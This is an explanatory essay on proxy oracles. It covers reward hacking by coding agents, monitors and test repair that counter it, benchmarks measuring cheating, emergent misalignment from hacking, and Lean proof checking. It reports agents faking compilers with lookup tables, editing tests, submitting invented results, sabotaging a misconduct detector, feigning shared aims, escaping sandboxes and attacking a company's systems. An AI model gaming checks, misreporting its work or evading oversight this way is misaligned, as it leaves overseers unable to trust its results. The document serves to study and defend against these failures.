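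The data came from over 125,000 sessions between the company's senior software engineers and the assistant. A language model classified each reply by whether the engineer was pleased with the assistant's previous step. A reply such as "No, revert it" counted as negative, while moving on to the next request counted as weakly positive at best. After the opening requests, 20% of replies were negative and 3.5% were positive. Training then made the assistant more likely to repeat steps that had pleased the engineers and less likely to repeat those that had annoyed them.

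The team compared this with training on the same sessions without the verdicts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the share of problems solved rose from 54.2% to 59.8%. On the company's own benchmark it rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. Both benchmarks check whether code works rather than whether anyone liked it, so the engineers' approval was a useful proxy for working code.

The method still relies on a language model to interpret users' replies for training, and Qwen Team did not report what happens under much stronger optimisation. The engineers were also unusually good judges, because they could run the code and had to deal with the consequences if it failed. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to apologise to their sister may never find out whether the advice was good.

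## Coding agents rewarded for passing tests

A coding agent is a language model that can open files, run commands and change a program over many steps before submitting it. Most programs come with tests, which are short scripts that run the program and compare what it does with what it should do. Developers train coding agents largely by using these tests as an oracle that needs no human judgement, and rewarding the agent if its version of the program passes.

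In each round of training, the agent gets a task, such as a bug report and a copy of the faulty program, and makes several separate attempts at it. A script runs the tests on each result and scores it 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. A model update then reinforces whatever the agent did in the passing attempts.

Qwen Team gets its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and record every change. Its pipeline takes a bug that somebody has already fixed, separates the fix from the tests that came with it, and restores the program to its faulty state. It keeps the task only if the tests fail on the faulty program and pass on the fixed one. This check is a sensible minimum, but it shows only that the tests distinguish one particular fix from no fix.

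A common update rule, called GRPO, gives each attempt a value relative to the other attempts at the same task:

value = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts at a hard bug. One attempt fixes it, three pass the tests by a trick and twelve fail. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets a value of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. The tricks together get three times as much reinforcement as the fix. If the agent instead fixes an easy bug in 12 of 16 attempts and passes the tests once by a trick, the trick gets a value of only about +0.5. Agents therefore tend to learn tricks on hard tasks first.

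Reward hacking is older than language models. Rogero's first example is a boat in a computer game that was supposed to complete a race but learned to speed round in circles collecting bonus items. Exame's *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026) recalls a similar case from Google DeepMind, in which an agent was supposed to stack one block on another. It was rewarded for the height of one part of the first block, and it flipped that block over instead.

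Those systems found their tricks by trying things more or less at random. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, recent models often reason about how they will be evaluated and then choose a multi-step trick.

### Passing without solving

The simplest trick is to write a program that handles the visible tests and nothing else. In an extreme example from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to write a C compiler, a program that translates code in the C programming language into instructions a processor can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only looked up answers in that table, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

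Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. But the search procedure kept whichever version did best on the visible tests, so it discarded the compiler and kept the table.

Agents can also interfere with the tests. In *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), some agents edited test files after being told not to. Others left the files alone but returned an object that evaluates as equal to anything a test compares it with.

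*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. The agent read the checking script, worked out that the script never opened the model, and submitted invented figures with an empty file. In its visible reasoning, it described this as prioritising a valid submission when time was short. Among models whose reasoning Thaman could read, 72% of hacks came with an explicit justification of this sort.

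A third trick is to look up the existing fix. Many tasks reuse bugs that somebody fixed years ago, so the fix may be on the web or in the project's history. A copied fix works and might please a user who had that bug. But developers want an agent that can fix new bugs, and rewarding copied fixes mainly teaches it to search.

### The Qwen monitoring experiment

Qwen Team studied these tricks while training one of its own models. It had already removed the most obvious leaks by deleting later changes from each project's history and cutting off the internet for tasks that didn't need it. It then used an automated review to examine what the agent did in its attempts at the training tasks, about 60% of which passed.

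| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitting the program to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the evaluation scripts | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up an external fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Only the last two were associated with above-average success. The low pass rate for tampering doesn't show that it is useless, since agents may resort to it when they are stuck.

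The team then trained the model with and without a monitor. For each attempt, the monitor checked the agent's commands, its internet access, the files it opened and edited, and the final change to the program. It looked for suspicious patterns from a list, such as searching for the original fix on GitHub, and reduced the reward if it found a match.

A fixed list of shortcuts would soon be out of date. Rogero describes an earlier Qwen project in which agents that could no longer use certain GitHub commands tried others. So after each stretch of training, the team sampled new attempts, especially ones that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. An AI reviewer checked them for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the list before training continued.

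Without the monitor, the pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of the passes came from shortcuts. Late in training, the rate of clean successes, which pass the tests without triggering the monitor, fell sharply in runs without the monitor but not in runs with it. The table gives the final results on three sets of real software bugs, as percentages of all attempts.

| Benchmark | Clean successes, no monitor | Clean successes, monitor | Hacked successes, no monitor | Hacked successes, monitor |
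| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49 | 64.98 | 41.35 | 0.70 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73 | 66.33 | 23.76 | 0.84 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43 | 50.27 | 20.61 | 0.13 |
| Average | 40.22 | 60.53 | 28.57 | 0.56 |

The ordinary pass rate, which counts both clean and hacked successes, was about 69% without the monitor and 61% with it, so a company that looked only at test results would have wrongly picked the model without the monitor.

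However, the same monitor shaped the training and defines "clean" here, so clean success is not a held-out measure. An agent that learned a shortcut missing from the list would get credit for an honest solution. Repeatedly updating the list makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

The measure can also be too harsh, because it counts every flagged success as a failure, even when the agent could have fixed the bug without help. Among unflagged attempts, about 65% passed in the unmonitored run and 61% in the monitored one. Clean successes therefore rose because far fewer attempts were flagged, while the success rate of unflagged attempts did not improve. This comparison is uncertain, because the unmonitored agent may have used its shortcuts mostly on the hardest bugs. Running both models with no way to look anything up would better test which had learned more.

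### Does hacking stop a model from learning?

*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used a more independent measure. The team, at the Chinese technology company Tencent, trained a small model on 256 programming tasks with known loopholes, and a separate auditor checked whether each solution was really correct. The auditor had no influence on the training except in one comparison run.

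With no defence, there was little hacking in the first 50 rounds of training, but it then rose sharply. In the last ten of 160 rounds, 66% of attempts were hacks. The researchers also tested the model on 120 new tasks, with eight tries at each. Before training, it honestly solved 24.2% of them at least once. Afterwards the figure was 21.7%, a difference well within the margin of error, so the training had not made the model better at programming.

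The team's preferred defence was to repair the tests during training. An attempt that exploits a loophole keeps its reward, but another AI model writes a patch for the tests. The patch takes effect only if it leaves the task unchanged, makes the exploit fail and still lets known good solutions pass. In the example with 16 attempts, the three tricks would score 0 with the patched tests, and the value of the real fix would rise from about 1.7 to 3.9.

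| Defence | Hacks, share of all training attempts | New tasks solved in eight tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Drop every task where a hack appears | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Give detected hacks no reward | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Leave detected hacks out of the update | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair the tests | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Repair did best, but most of the improvement came from no longer rewarding hacks, by whatever method. Dropping tasks failed because it removed 251 of the 256 tasks, hard ones first. Penalising a model for what its visible reasoning reveals is riskier, because it can teach the model to keep misbehaving and hide it.

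The researchers used a model with only 4 billion parameters and first trained it on 3,000 examples of hacking, so the experiment is better evidence that hacking can happen than of how often it does. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that getting models to hack through reinforcement learning was harder than expected, even with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. The group suspects that the Qwen 3 models it used don't readily generalise hacking from one problem to another.

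In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), training on one flawed version of a check gave worse true performance than training on the exact version in every replication, and the difference was statistically significant in most of them. The task used rules that allow or block actions on a computer system, for which a program can calculate exactly how good each answer is. Few real programming tasks have an exact check to compare with.

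Developers can look for signs of gaming by comparing scores on several benchmarks. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run whose score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put a fairly small model at the top of the leaderboard. Other benchmarks did not show a similar jump, so the company suspected a hack and soon found it.

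### Telling agents not to cheat

One response is to tell the agent not to do this. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, gave a model the same task with different instructions added and counted how often it hacked. Rogero reproduces these results from 2025.

| Added instruction | Attempts with reward hacking |
| --- | --- |
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
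| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the result will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

These differences are small, and one goes the wrong way. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, found much the same with seven newer agents. The agents built prediction models from data tables containing a planted shortcut. In one task, the same people or devices appeared in both the training data and the public test data, so an agent could look up much of the answer. This raised the public score but didn't help on a hidden test with new cases. A rule against such shortcuts cut the average rate of hacking only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24 percentage points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.

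Zhong and colleagues found a far larger effect. On one set of coding problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction and 1% under a strict one. The strict instruction told the agent to stop if the tests contradicted the task, explain what was wrong, and not shape its code to pass them. On a harder set, based on real software projects, similar wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. But when the researchers also let agents end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's rate dropped from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, dropped from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

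The instructions that worked best described the exact problem and gave the agent something else to do when it was stuck. "Do not cheat" leaves the agent to decide what counts as cheating and offers no alternative. Specific instructions may work less well on problems nobody has foreseen.

### Measuring how often agents cheat

ImpossibleBench consists of coding tasks that no agent can pass honestly. Zhong and colleagues took problems from two existing benchmarks and used a language model to alter the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. For instance, a test might require a function to return 3 when the instructions say 2. The agent had to follow the instructions where the two disagreed, so every pass counted as cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the software-project tasks in which one expected result was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It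 passed only 2.9% of the short programming problems with one wrong result.

The design makes cheating easy to count, but it puts agents in an unusual situation. A programmer who found a test that conflicted with the instructions might reasonably suspect that the instructions were wrong. The strict wording addresses much of this objection by telling agents what to do, and many still cheated.

Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the normal problems because they could no longer learn from failed tests. Giving them read-only access to the tests restored their performance on normal problems, but stopped only the cheating that involved changing test files.

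Thaman gave agents tasks that they could solve honestly, such as cleaning data or finding the cause of a fault in a log, and used software rules to check the record of each run for hacking, such as reading a file of precomputed answers. Across 13 models, the hacking rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design and initial training as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. Reinforcement learning is the likely cause of the difference, because R1-Zero's later training relied on it while V3's relied mostly on examples, though their later training also differed in other ways.

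Thaman also made the tasks harder to complete honestly without changing the available shortcuts, and every model's rate went up. R1-Zero's rose to 22.3%, and the two Claude models' to 1.8% and 1.2%, although increases that small could be due to chance. Simple precautions, such as moving the grader's files out of reach and checking intermediate steps, cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8% with almost no effect on how many tasks the agents completed.

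SpecBench measures something broader. Zhao and colleagues asked agents to write 30 programs, from a small tool of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine the same features. The researchers define the reward-hacking gap as:

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every agent tested could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the gaps varied widely. Among the worst 10% of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the program.

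Much of this gap is ordinary failure. One agent wrote a database that handled each type of query correctly but failed on queries that combined types, so it passed all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate, and that deliberate exploits like the fake compiler were rare. Adding tests that combine features reduced the database gap from 35 points to 9, but the compiler's gap grew by 25 points, so better tests help only if the agent can do the work.

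Newer benchmarks give very different cheating rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates on the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench ranging from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. A Ukrainian news report, 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, says that each CheatBench task contains a file with a ready-made answer that the agent has not been told to avoid, and gives GPT-6 Astra a rate of 48.2%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 0.8% on a tracker run by the security company Gray Swan.

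OpenAI may have improved the model between versions, but the tests also differ. Claude Opus 4.5 never hacked on Thaman's standard tasks, yet its successor, Opus 4.6, hacked in 76% of its runs on BaitBench. The rate on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will cheat elsewhere. Serious cases seem much rarer in ordinary use. Rogero cites a review of real coding conversations by the research group Transluce, which found that agents often exaggerated their success or weakened checks on their work, and that nearly 2% of the conversations contained a severe case.

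### What cheating does to measurements

METR estimates an AI model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which it caught cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) got three results, depending on how it treated attempts that involved cheating.

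| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measure of the model's ability. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Counting it as failure, METR's usual practice, assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly. Leaving it out removes many of the longest tasks, which matter most for the estimate. METR instead judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

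In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain tried to separate ability from cheating on SWE-bench Pro. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a coding tool, builds its own models and promotes its own benchmark, so the figures that follow are a vendor's. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max and judged that the model had retrieved a known fix in 63% of the successful ones. Cursor then blocked access to the web and to each project's history and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

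The rerun suggests that the score is more meaningful than the 63% implies. If the auditor was right that 63% of successes were retrieved, retrieval accounted for about 55 of the original 87 points, yet blocking it lowered the score by only 14 points. The model could probably have solved about three-quarters of the bugs whose fixes it looked up. Counting every lookup as a failure, as Qwen Team's clean rate does, can therefore make a model look much weaker than it is.

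Neither score measures skill alone. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken.

### Do abler models cheat more?

The studies disagree, partly because they count different things.

| Study | What it counts | Do abler models do more of it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing tests that contradict the instructions | Generally yes, but newer Claude models did less than an older one |
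| Jain | Points lost when an agent can't look up the fix | Yes for newer Claude models, with smaller gaps for GPT models |
| Zhao and colleagues | Difference between visible and hidden test scores | No, they did less |
| Thaman | Improper steps during tasks with an honest solution | No clear pattern |

Zhao and colleagues' result is the easiest to explain, because a weak model that can't combine a database's features shows a large gap even if it never tries to cheat. The gap therefore partly measures incompetence. Impossible tasks have the opposite bias, because a model that programs well can more easily find a trick that works.

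In Thaman's data, Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks (88.5% and 87.9%), but their hacking rates were 0% and 11.8%. Training seems to matter at least as much as ability. Ability probably has opposing effects on hacking, because a more capable model needs shortcuts less often on any given task, but it can find more of them and people give it harder tasks.

### From cheating to other misconduct

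Cheating on a programming test is fairly harmless unless it teaches a model something more general. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it does. They gave a model hints about ways to manipulate its reward and then trained it on real programming tasks, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an open replication, copied loopholes from their study, including ending a program before the tests run and changing the test report to "passed".

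The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to share its developers' aims, although nobody had trained it to do so. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their own safety study, it deliberately produced a weak tool for detecting misconduct. After further training on human approval, it behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks, which an ordinary chat would not reveal.

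A later study suggests narrower effects. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model hacked readily but was no worse than the normal one on safety tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It misbehaved in such cases when the researchers told it that someone would grade the result and made the grader easy to see. Exame reports that it also broke out of an isolated area in simulated security tests and tried to obtain passwords or similar credentials.

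Both results can be right, since the studies used different models and training. If the later result is typical, the danger is greatest when an agent is working for a score, and developers routinely train and test agents that way. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to cheat on a test they had been given.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. The model still hacks, but much less of the other misconduct follows. Strict warnings against hacking produced far more of that misconduct. The proposed explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking a rule learns to break rules in general, while a model given permission to hack learns only that hacking is acceptable when somebody allows it.

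*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes inoculation as tying bad behaviour to instructions that the model won't normally see in use. This suggests that the method could fail if a later prompt resembles those instructions. Rogero reports that nobody understands well why inoculation works and that researchers have already shown gaps in it. Rogero cites a 2026 paper by Jan Dubiński and colleagues on how common remedies can hide misconduct until some feature of the context triggers it. MacDiarmid and colleagues themselves recommend inoculation only as one safeguard among several. It also leaves the loophole open, so a model trained this way could behave well everywhere else without having learned to fix the bug.

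## Machine-checked proofs, where a cheap check mostly holds

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input to a program, while a test suite checks only the inputs somebody thought to try. A computer can check the proof if someone writes it precisely enough. Programs for writing and checking such proofs are called proof assistants, and much recent AI work uses one called Lean. As an oracle, Lean is fast and uses little compute, and its verdicts don't become less reliable when a system searches hard for something Lean will accept.

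### How Lean checks a proof

Checking a proof in Lean involves three things:

- a formal statement, which is the claim written in Lean's own language with every term defined;
- a candidate proof, which can come from a person, an AI system or anywhere else;
- the kernel, a small program that accepts the proof only if each step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier results by fixed rules.

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "even" means twice some whole number, we can write the numbers as 2j and 2k. Their sum can be rewritten as 2(j + k), which is twice a whole number. The kernel checks that a rule of arithmetic permits the rewriting and that the result fits the definition. The claim that the sum of two odd numbers is odd is false, so no valid series of steps leads to it, and the kernel would reject every attempted proof even if a system submitted a billion of them.

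The 99.9% accurate checker described earlier let through about ten bad outputs when a system generated 10,000 candidates, but a sound kernel lets through none, however many candidates there are. With a sound kernel, searching harder only increases the number of true statements that get proofs.

This guarantee depends on the kernel and the axioms. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, and anyone can prove anything from a false axiom such as 0 = 1. Lean can list the axioms that a proof relies on, so a suspicious one is easy to spot. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* (Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues) describes kernel bugs as rare in decades of use. A system under heavy optimisation pressure might find a bug that people have missed, but running the proof through a second, independently written checker reduces this risk.

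The kernel has false negatives. It rejects a proof with a small gap even if the theorem is true, and it can't confirm a true statement until somebody finds a proof.

### Proving the wrong statement

The larger risk is that the formal statement doesn't mean what its author intended. Suppose a programmer wants a program to sort a list of numbers, but specifies only that no number in the output may be smaller than the one before it. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. Lean would accept a valid proof that the program meets the specification for every possible input. A single test of whether the program turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3 would have caught the problem.

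The programmer might add to the specification that the output must contain every number in the input and no others. A program that turns 2, 2, 1 into 1, 2 could still pass, because the specification doesn't mention repeats. The correct version requires each number to appear in the output exactly as often as in the input. If the specification only required the output to be in order, a system rewarded for proofs would probably find a program that always returns an empty list long before it found a real sorting method, since both the program and its proof are shorter.

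Amrollahi and colleagues accept that this is a way to game proofs, but argue that a specification is easier to review than a test suite because its literal meaning isn't open to dispute, even if reviewers disagree about whether it captures the right intention. Reviewers also don't need to read the proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's agents produced about 13 million lines of code formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem fits on one line: if *n* is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. A reviewer can check that line in a minute, and the kernel checks the rest.

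A statement is much harder to review when it depends on long definitions. If one AI system writes both the specification and the proof, it can also make its work easier by choosing a weak specification. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore want human experts to review each specification once, before anyone uses it to evaluate a model.

### How often formalisations go wrong

People increasingly use AI to translate ordinary mathematics and software requirements into Lean, which is called autoformalisation. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, provide one of the few measurements of how often the translation is faithful. Their system looks for coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, as in ImpossibleBench, before an agent has a chance to cheat on them. It works as follows:

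1. One AI agent reads the task description and writes a formal specification without seeing the tests.
2. A second agent translates the tests into Lean.
3. A third connects the two, and the kernel checks whether they conflict.

The specification's author can't see the tests, so that a corrupted test can't corrupt the specification too. If the kernel confirms a conflict, no program can satisfy both translations. This proves the original task impossible only if the translations are accurate, which the kernel can't check.

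A manual audit found that 8 of 60 such certificates (about 13%) were unfaithful, though with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 24%. When Biyani and Dvijotham ran the system with GPT-5.6 Sol on the unaltered tasks, it reported conflicts in 6.0% of them. The system was still useful, because it declared only 8.1% of the conflicted tasks free of conflict, compared with 39.8% for a language model that simply judged them. It also returned "inconclusive" in about a third of its runs on conflicted tasks.

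These figures are for software tasks, and formalised mathematics may be different. According to Quanta Magazine, a May 2026 paper from Meta that claimed to formalise 26 mathematics textbooks was full of errors, but AI systems improved greatly over the summer. Experts accepted Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem. In November, independent experts were also satisfied with several large formalisations by the startup Axiom Math, including the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages. Axiom said the work uncovered 96 minor errors in 47 of the published papers. This is good evidence that autoformalisation can work, but it doesn't give an error rate, because companies choose which projects to announce.

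### AlphaEvolve and numerical checkers

Some mathematical problems ask for an object that scores as high as possible, such as an arrangement of circles or a set of points. A program can often calculate the score without any proof. AlphaEvolve, Google's guess-and-check system, keeps a collection of programs and uses a language model to rewrite some of the better ones. An evaluator runs the new versions and scores their output, and the best become the starting point for the next round. In an example from *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), the programs output the centres of circles, and the evaluator rejects malformed answers and scores the others by the radius it calculates.

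In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) also credits AlphaEvolve with better methods for multiplying matrices of complex numbers and a better lower bound on a kissing number, which is how many equal spheres can touch a central one.

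Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the set-up. Some flaws came from using cheap, unreliable language models for part of the evaluation, and others from checking a condition at only a limited number of points when it must hold everywhere.

Suppose a function must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at all eleven points but −1 halfway between them. A finer grid wouldn't solve the problem, because a higher-frequency wave would still pass. A better evaluator would calculate how steeply the function can change and use this to rule out dips below zero between the points.

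They advise designing evaluators carefully, partly to steer the search away from trivial solutions. They also replaced numerical evidence with proof for one problem, which concerns Kakeya sets (sets that contain a line in every direction) in spaces with a finite number of points. AlphaEvolve found a new construction in three dimensions, and another Google system, Deep Think, produced a formula for its size and a proof. The researchers compared the formula with the actual sizes in several cases, and a third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean.

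The strongest check, a machine-checked proof, was available only for the easier result. The proof in four dimensions was too difficult for AlphaProof, and there was no exact formula to compare with the numbers, so the researchers checked the proof by hand.

A score can also be useful for guiding a search even if it isn't the right way to judge the result. For a problem about cylinders that must all touch each other, Georgiev and colleagues used a score based on distances, because counting the cylinders that touched would have given little indication of whether the search was getting closer. The distance score is a proxy, but gaming it would do little harm as long as someone checks at the end that the cylinders all touch.

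### OpenAI's mathematical results

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third.

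The number of attempts matters for results without a Lean proof. Even if the model rarely writes a wrong proof that looks convincing, a few are likely to turn up among thousands of problems.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated the main argument of one and a construction used in the other two, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised fourteen others, repairing the proofs in some. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits its own audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

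Proof checkers are good at catching wrong signs. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the majority that had not been verified in Lean.

These are mostly expectations rather than verdicts on particular papers. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his area, and found seven that seemed relevant. Only one of the seven was formally verified. Even the Lean proofs needed human attention, because Leech and colleagues report that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

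The same question arose over OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof, but Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that the two don't correspond. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the theorem still holds, but a reader can't use the Lean proof to justify the steps in the written proof.

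Hansen also argues that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This is a good reason to doubt that a fully automatic translator could always be right. But the argument is about all possible texts, and people can still settle what a particular theorem means.

In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense, and described this as part of another famous prize problem. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, disputes that it counts as part of the problem in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, which he wrote after a group of physicists released the Lean code. He points out that the official description of the problem excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties. If he is right, Lean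 correctly verified a theorem, but OpenAI described it as a more important one.

Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem is true, which the kernel doesn't measure. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe the Navier–Stokes proof is correct but have learned very little from its dense 166-page manuscript. If AI companies compete only on the number of verified theorems, they have little reason to make their proofs readable.

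### Proofs for ordinary software

A proof about a program can catch mistakes that tests miss. Amrollahi and colleagues give a simple calculation. If a program fails on a fraction ε of inputs, the chance that it passes *k* randomly chosen tests is:

(1 − ε)ᵏ

A program that fails on one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. Good testers choose difficult cases, which makes them more likely to find the failure, but they can only test the cases they think of.

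One of their real examples comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. It had a function that was supposed to list derangements, which are reorderings that leave nothing in its original place. The function compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. Given the list 1, 0, it accepted 1, 0 as a derangement, although nothing had moved. The project's tests all passed because the error has no effect on a list that is already sorted.

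Amrollahi and colleagues wrote a short Lean specification requiring every accepted candidate to differ from the original list at every position. The old code violates it and the corrected code satisfies it. They wrote it only to distinguish the bug from its fix, so a function that rejects every candidate would also satisfy it. The specification would therefore be a poor reward for training a coding agent, like the sorting specification that allows an empty list.

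They also tested how often language models could prove their own programs correct. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 wrote small Lean programs for two benchmarks, Verina and VeriBench. If a program passed its tests, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if these failed, another 50 to prove it wrong.

| Outcome | Verina, Opus 4.6 | Verina, GPT-5.1 | VeriBench, Opus 4.6 | VeriBench, GPT-5.1 |
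| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proved correct | 15.3% | 18.5% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Passed the tests, no proof either way | 59.8% | 53.4% | 38.6% | 28.1% |
| Proved wrong after passing the tests | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Failed the tests | 5.3% | 4.2% | 39.9% | 34.0% |
| No usable program | 19.6% | 23.8% | 20.9% | 37.3% |

Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the unproved programs are probably correct. The table is therefore better evidence that proofs were hard to get than that the tests were misleading. Both models also predate the improvements Quanta Magazine describes, so newer models would probably prove more programs correct.

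Ordinary software is harder to verify than these single functions, for several reasons:

- Someone has to write and review a specification, and most projects have none.
- Real programs span many files, store data that changes over time and often do several things at once. Amrollahi and colleagues say the tools for reasoning about such code in Lean are still under construction.
- Most programs are in other languages, so the proof may be about a Lean model of the program rather than the program itself.

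A bug in Java's standard library shows why the formal model must match the real machine. Binary search finds the middle of a range by adding the two ends and halving the result. In Java's version, the sum could become too large for the computer's number format, and nobody noticed for nearly a decade because no test used a long enough list. A proof would have caught the bug if the formal model included the limit on the size of numbers. If the model used unlimited whole numbers, the proof would have succeeded even though the program still failed on very long lists.

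## What the cases share and where they differ

In all five cases, an oracle that is easy to run gives a score U, which stands in for a target value V that is hard to observe. A teacher or a training algorithm keeps whatever scores well. At first U rises and falls with V, but some ways of raising U leave V unchanged or reduce it. The oracle's error is the difference X = U − V, and much of the theory concerns how optimising U affects X.

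### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

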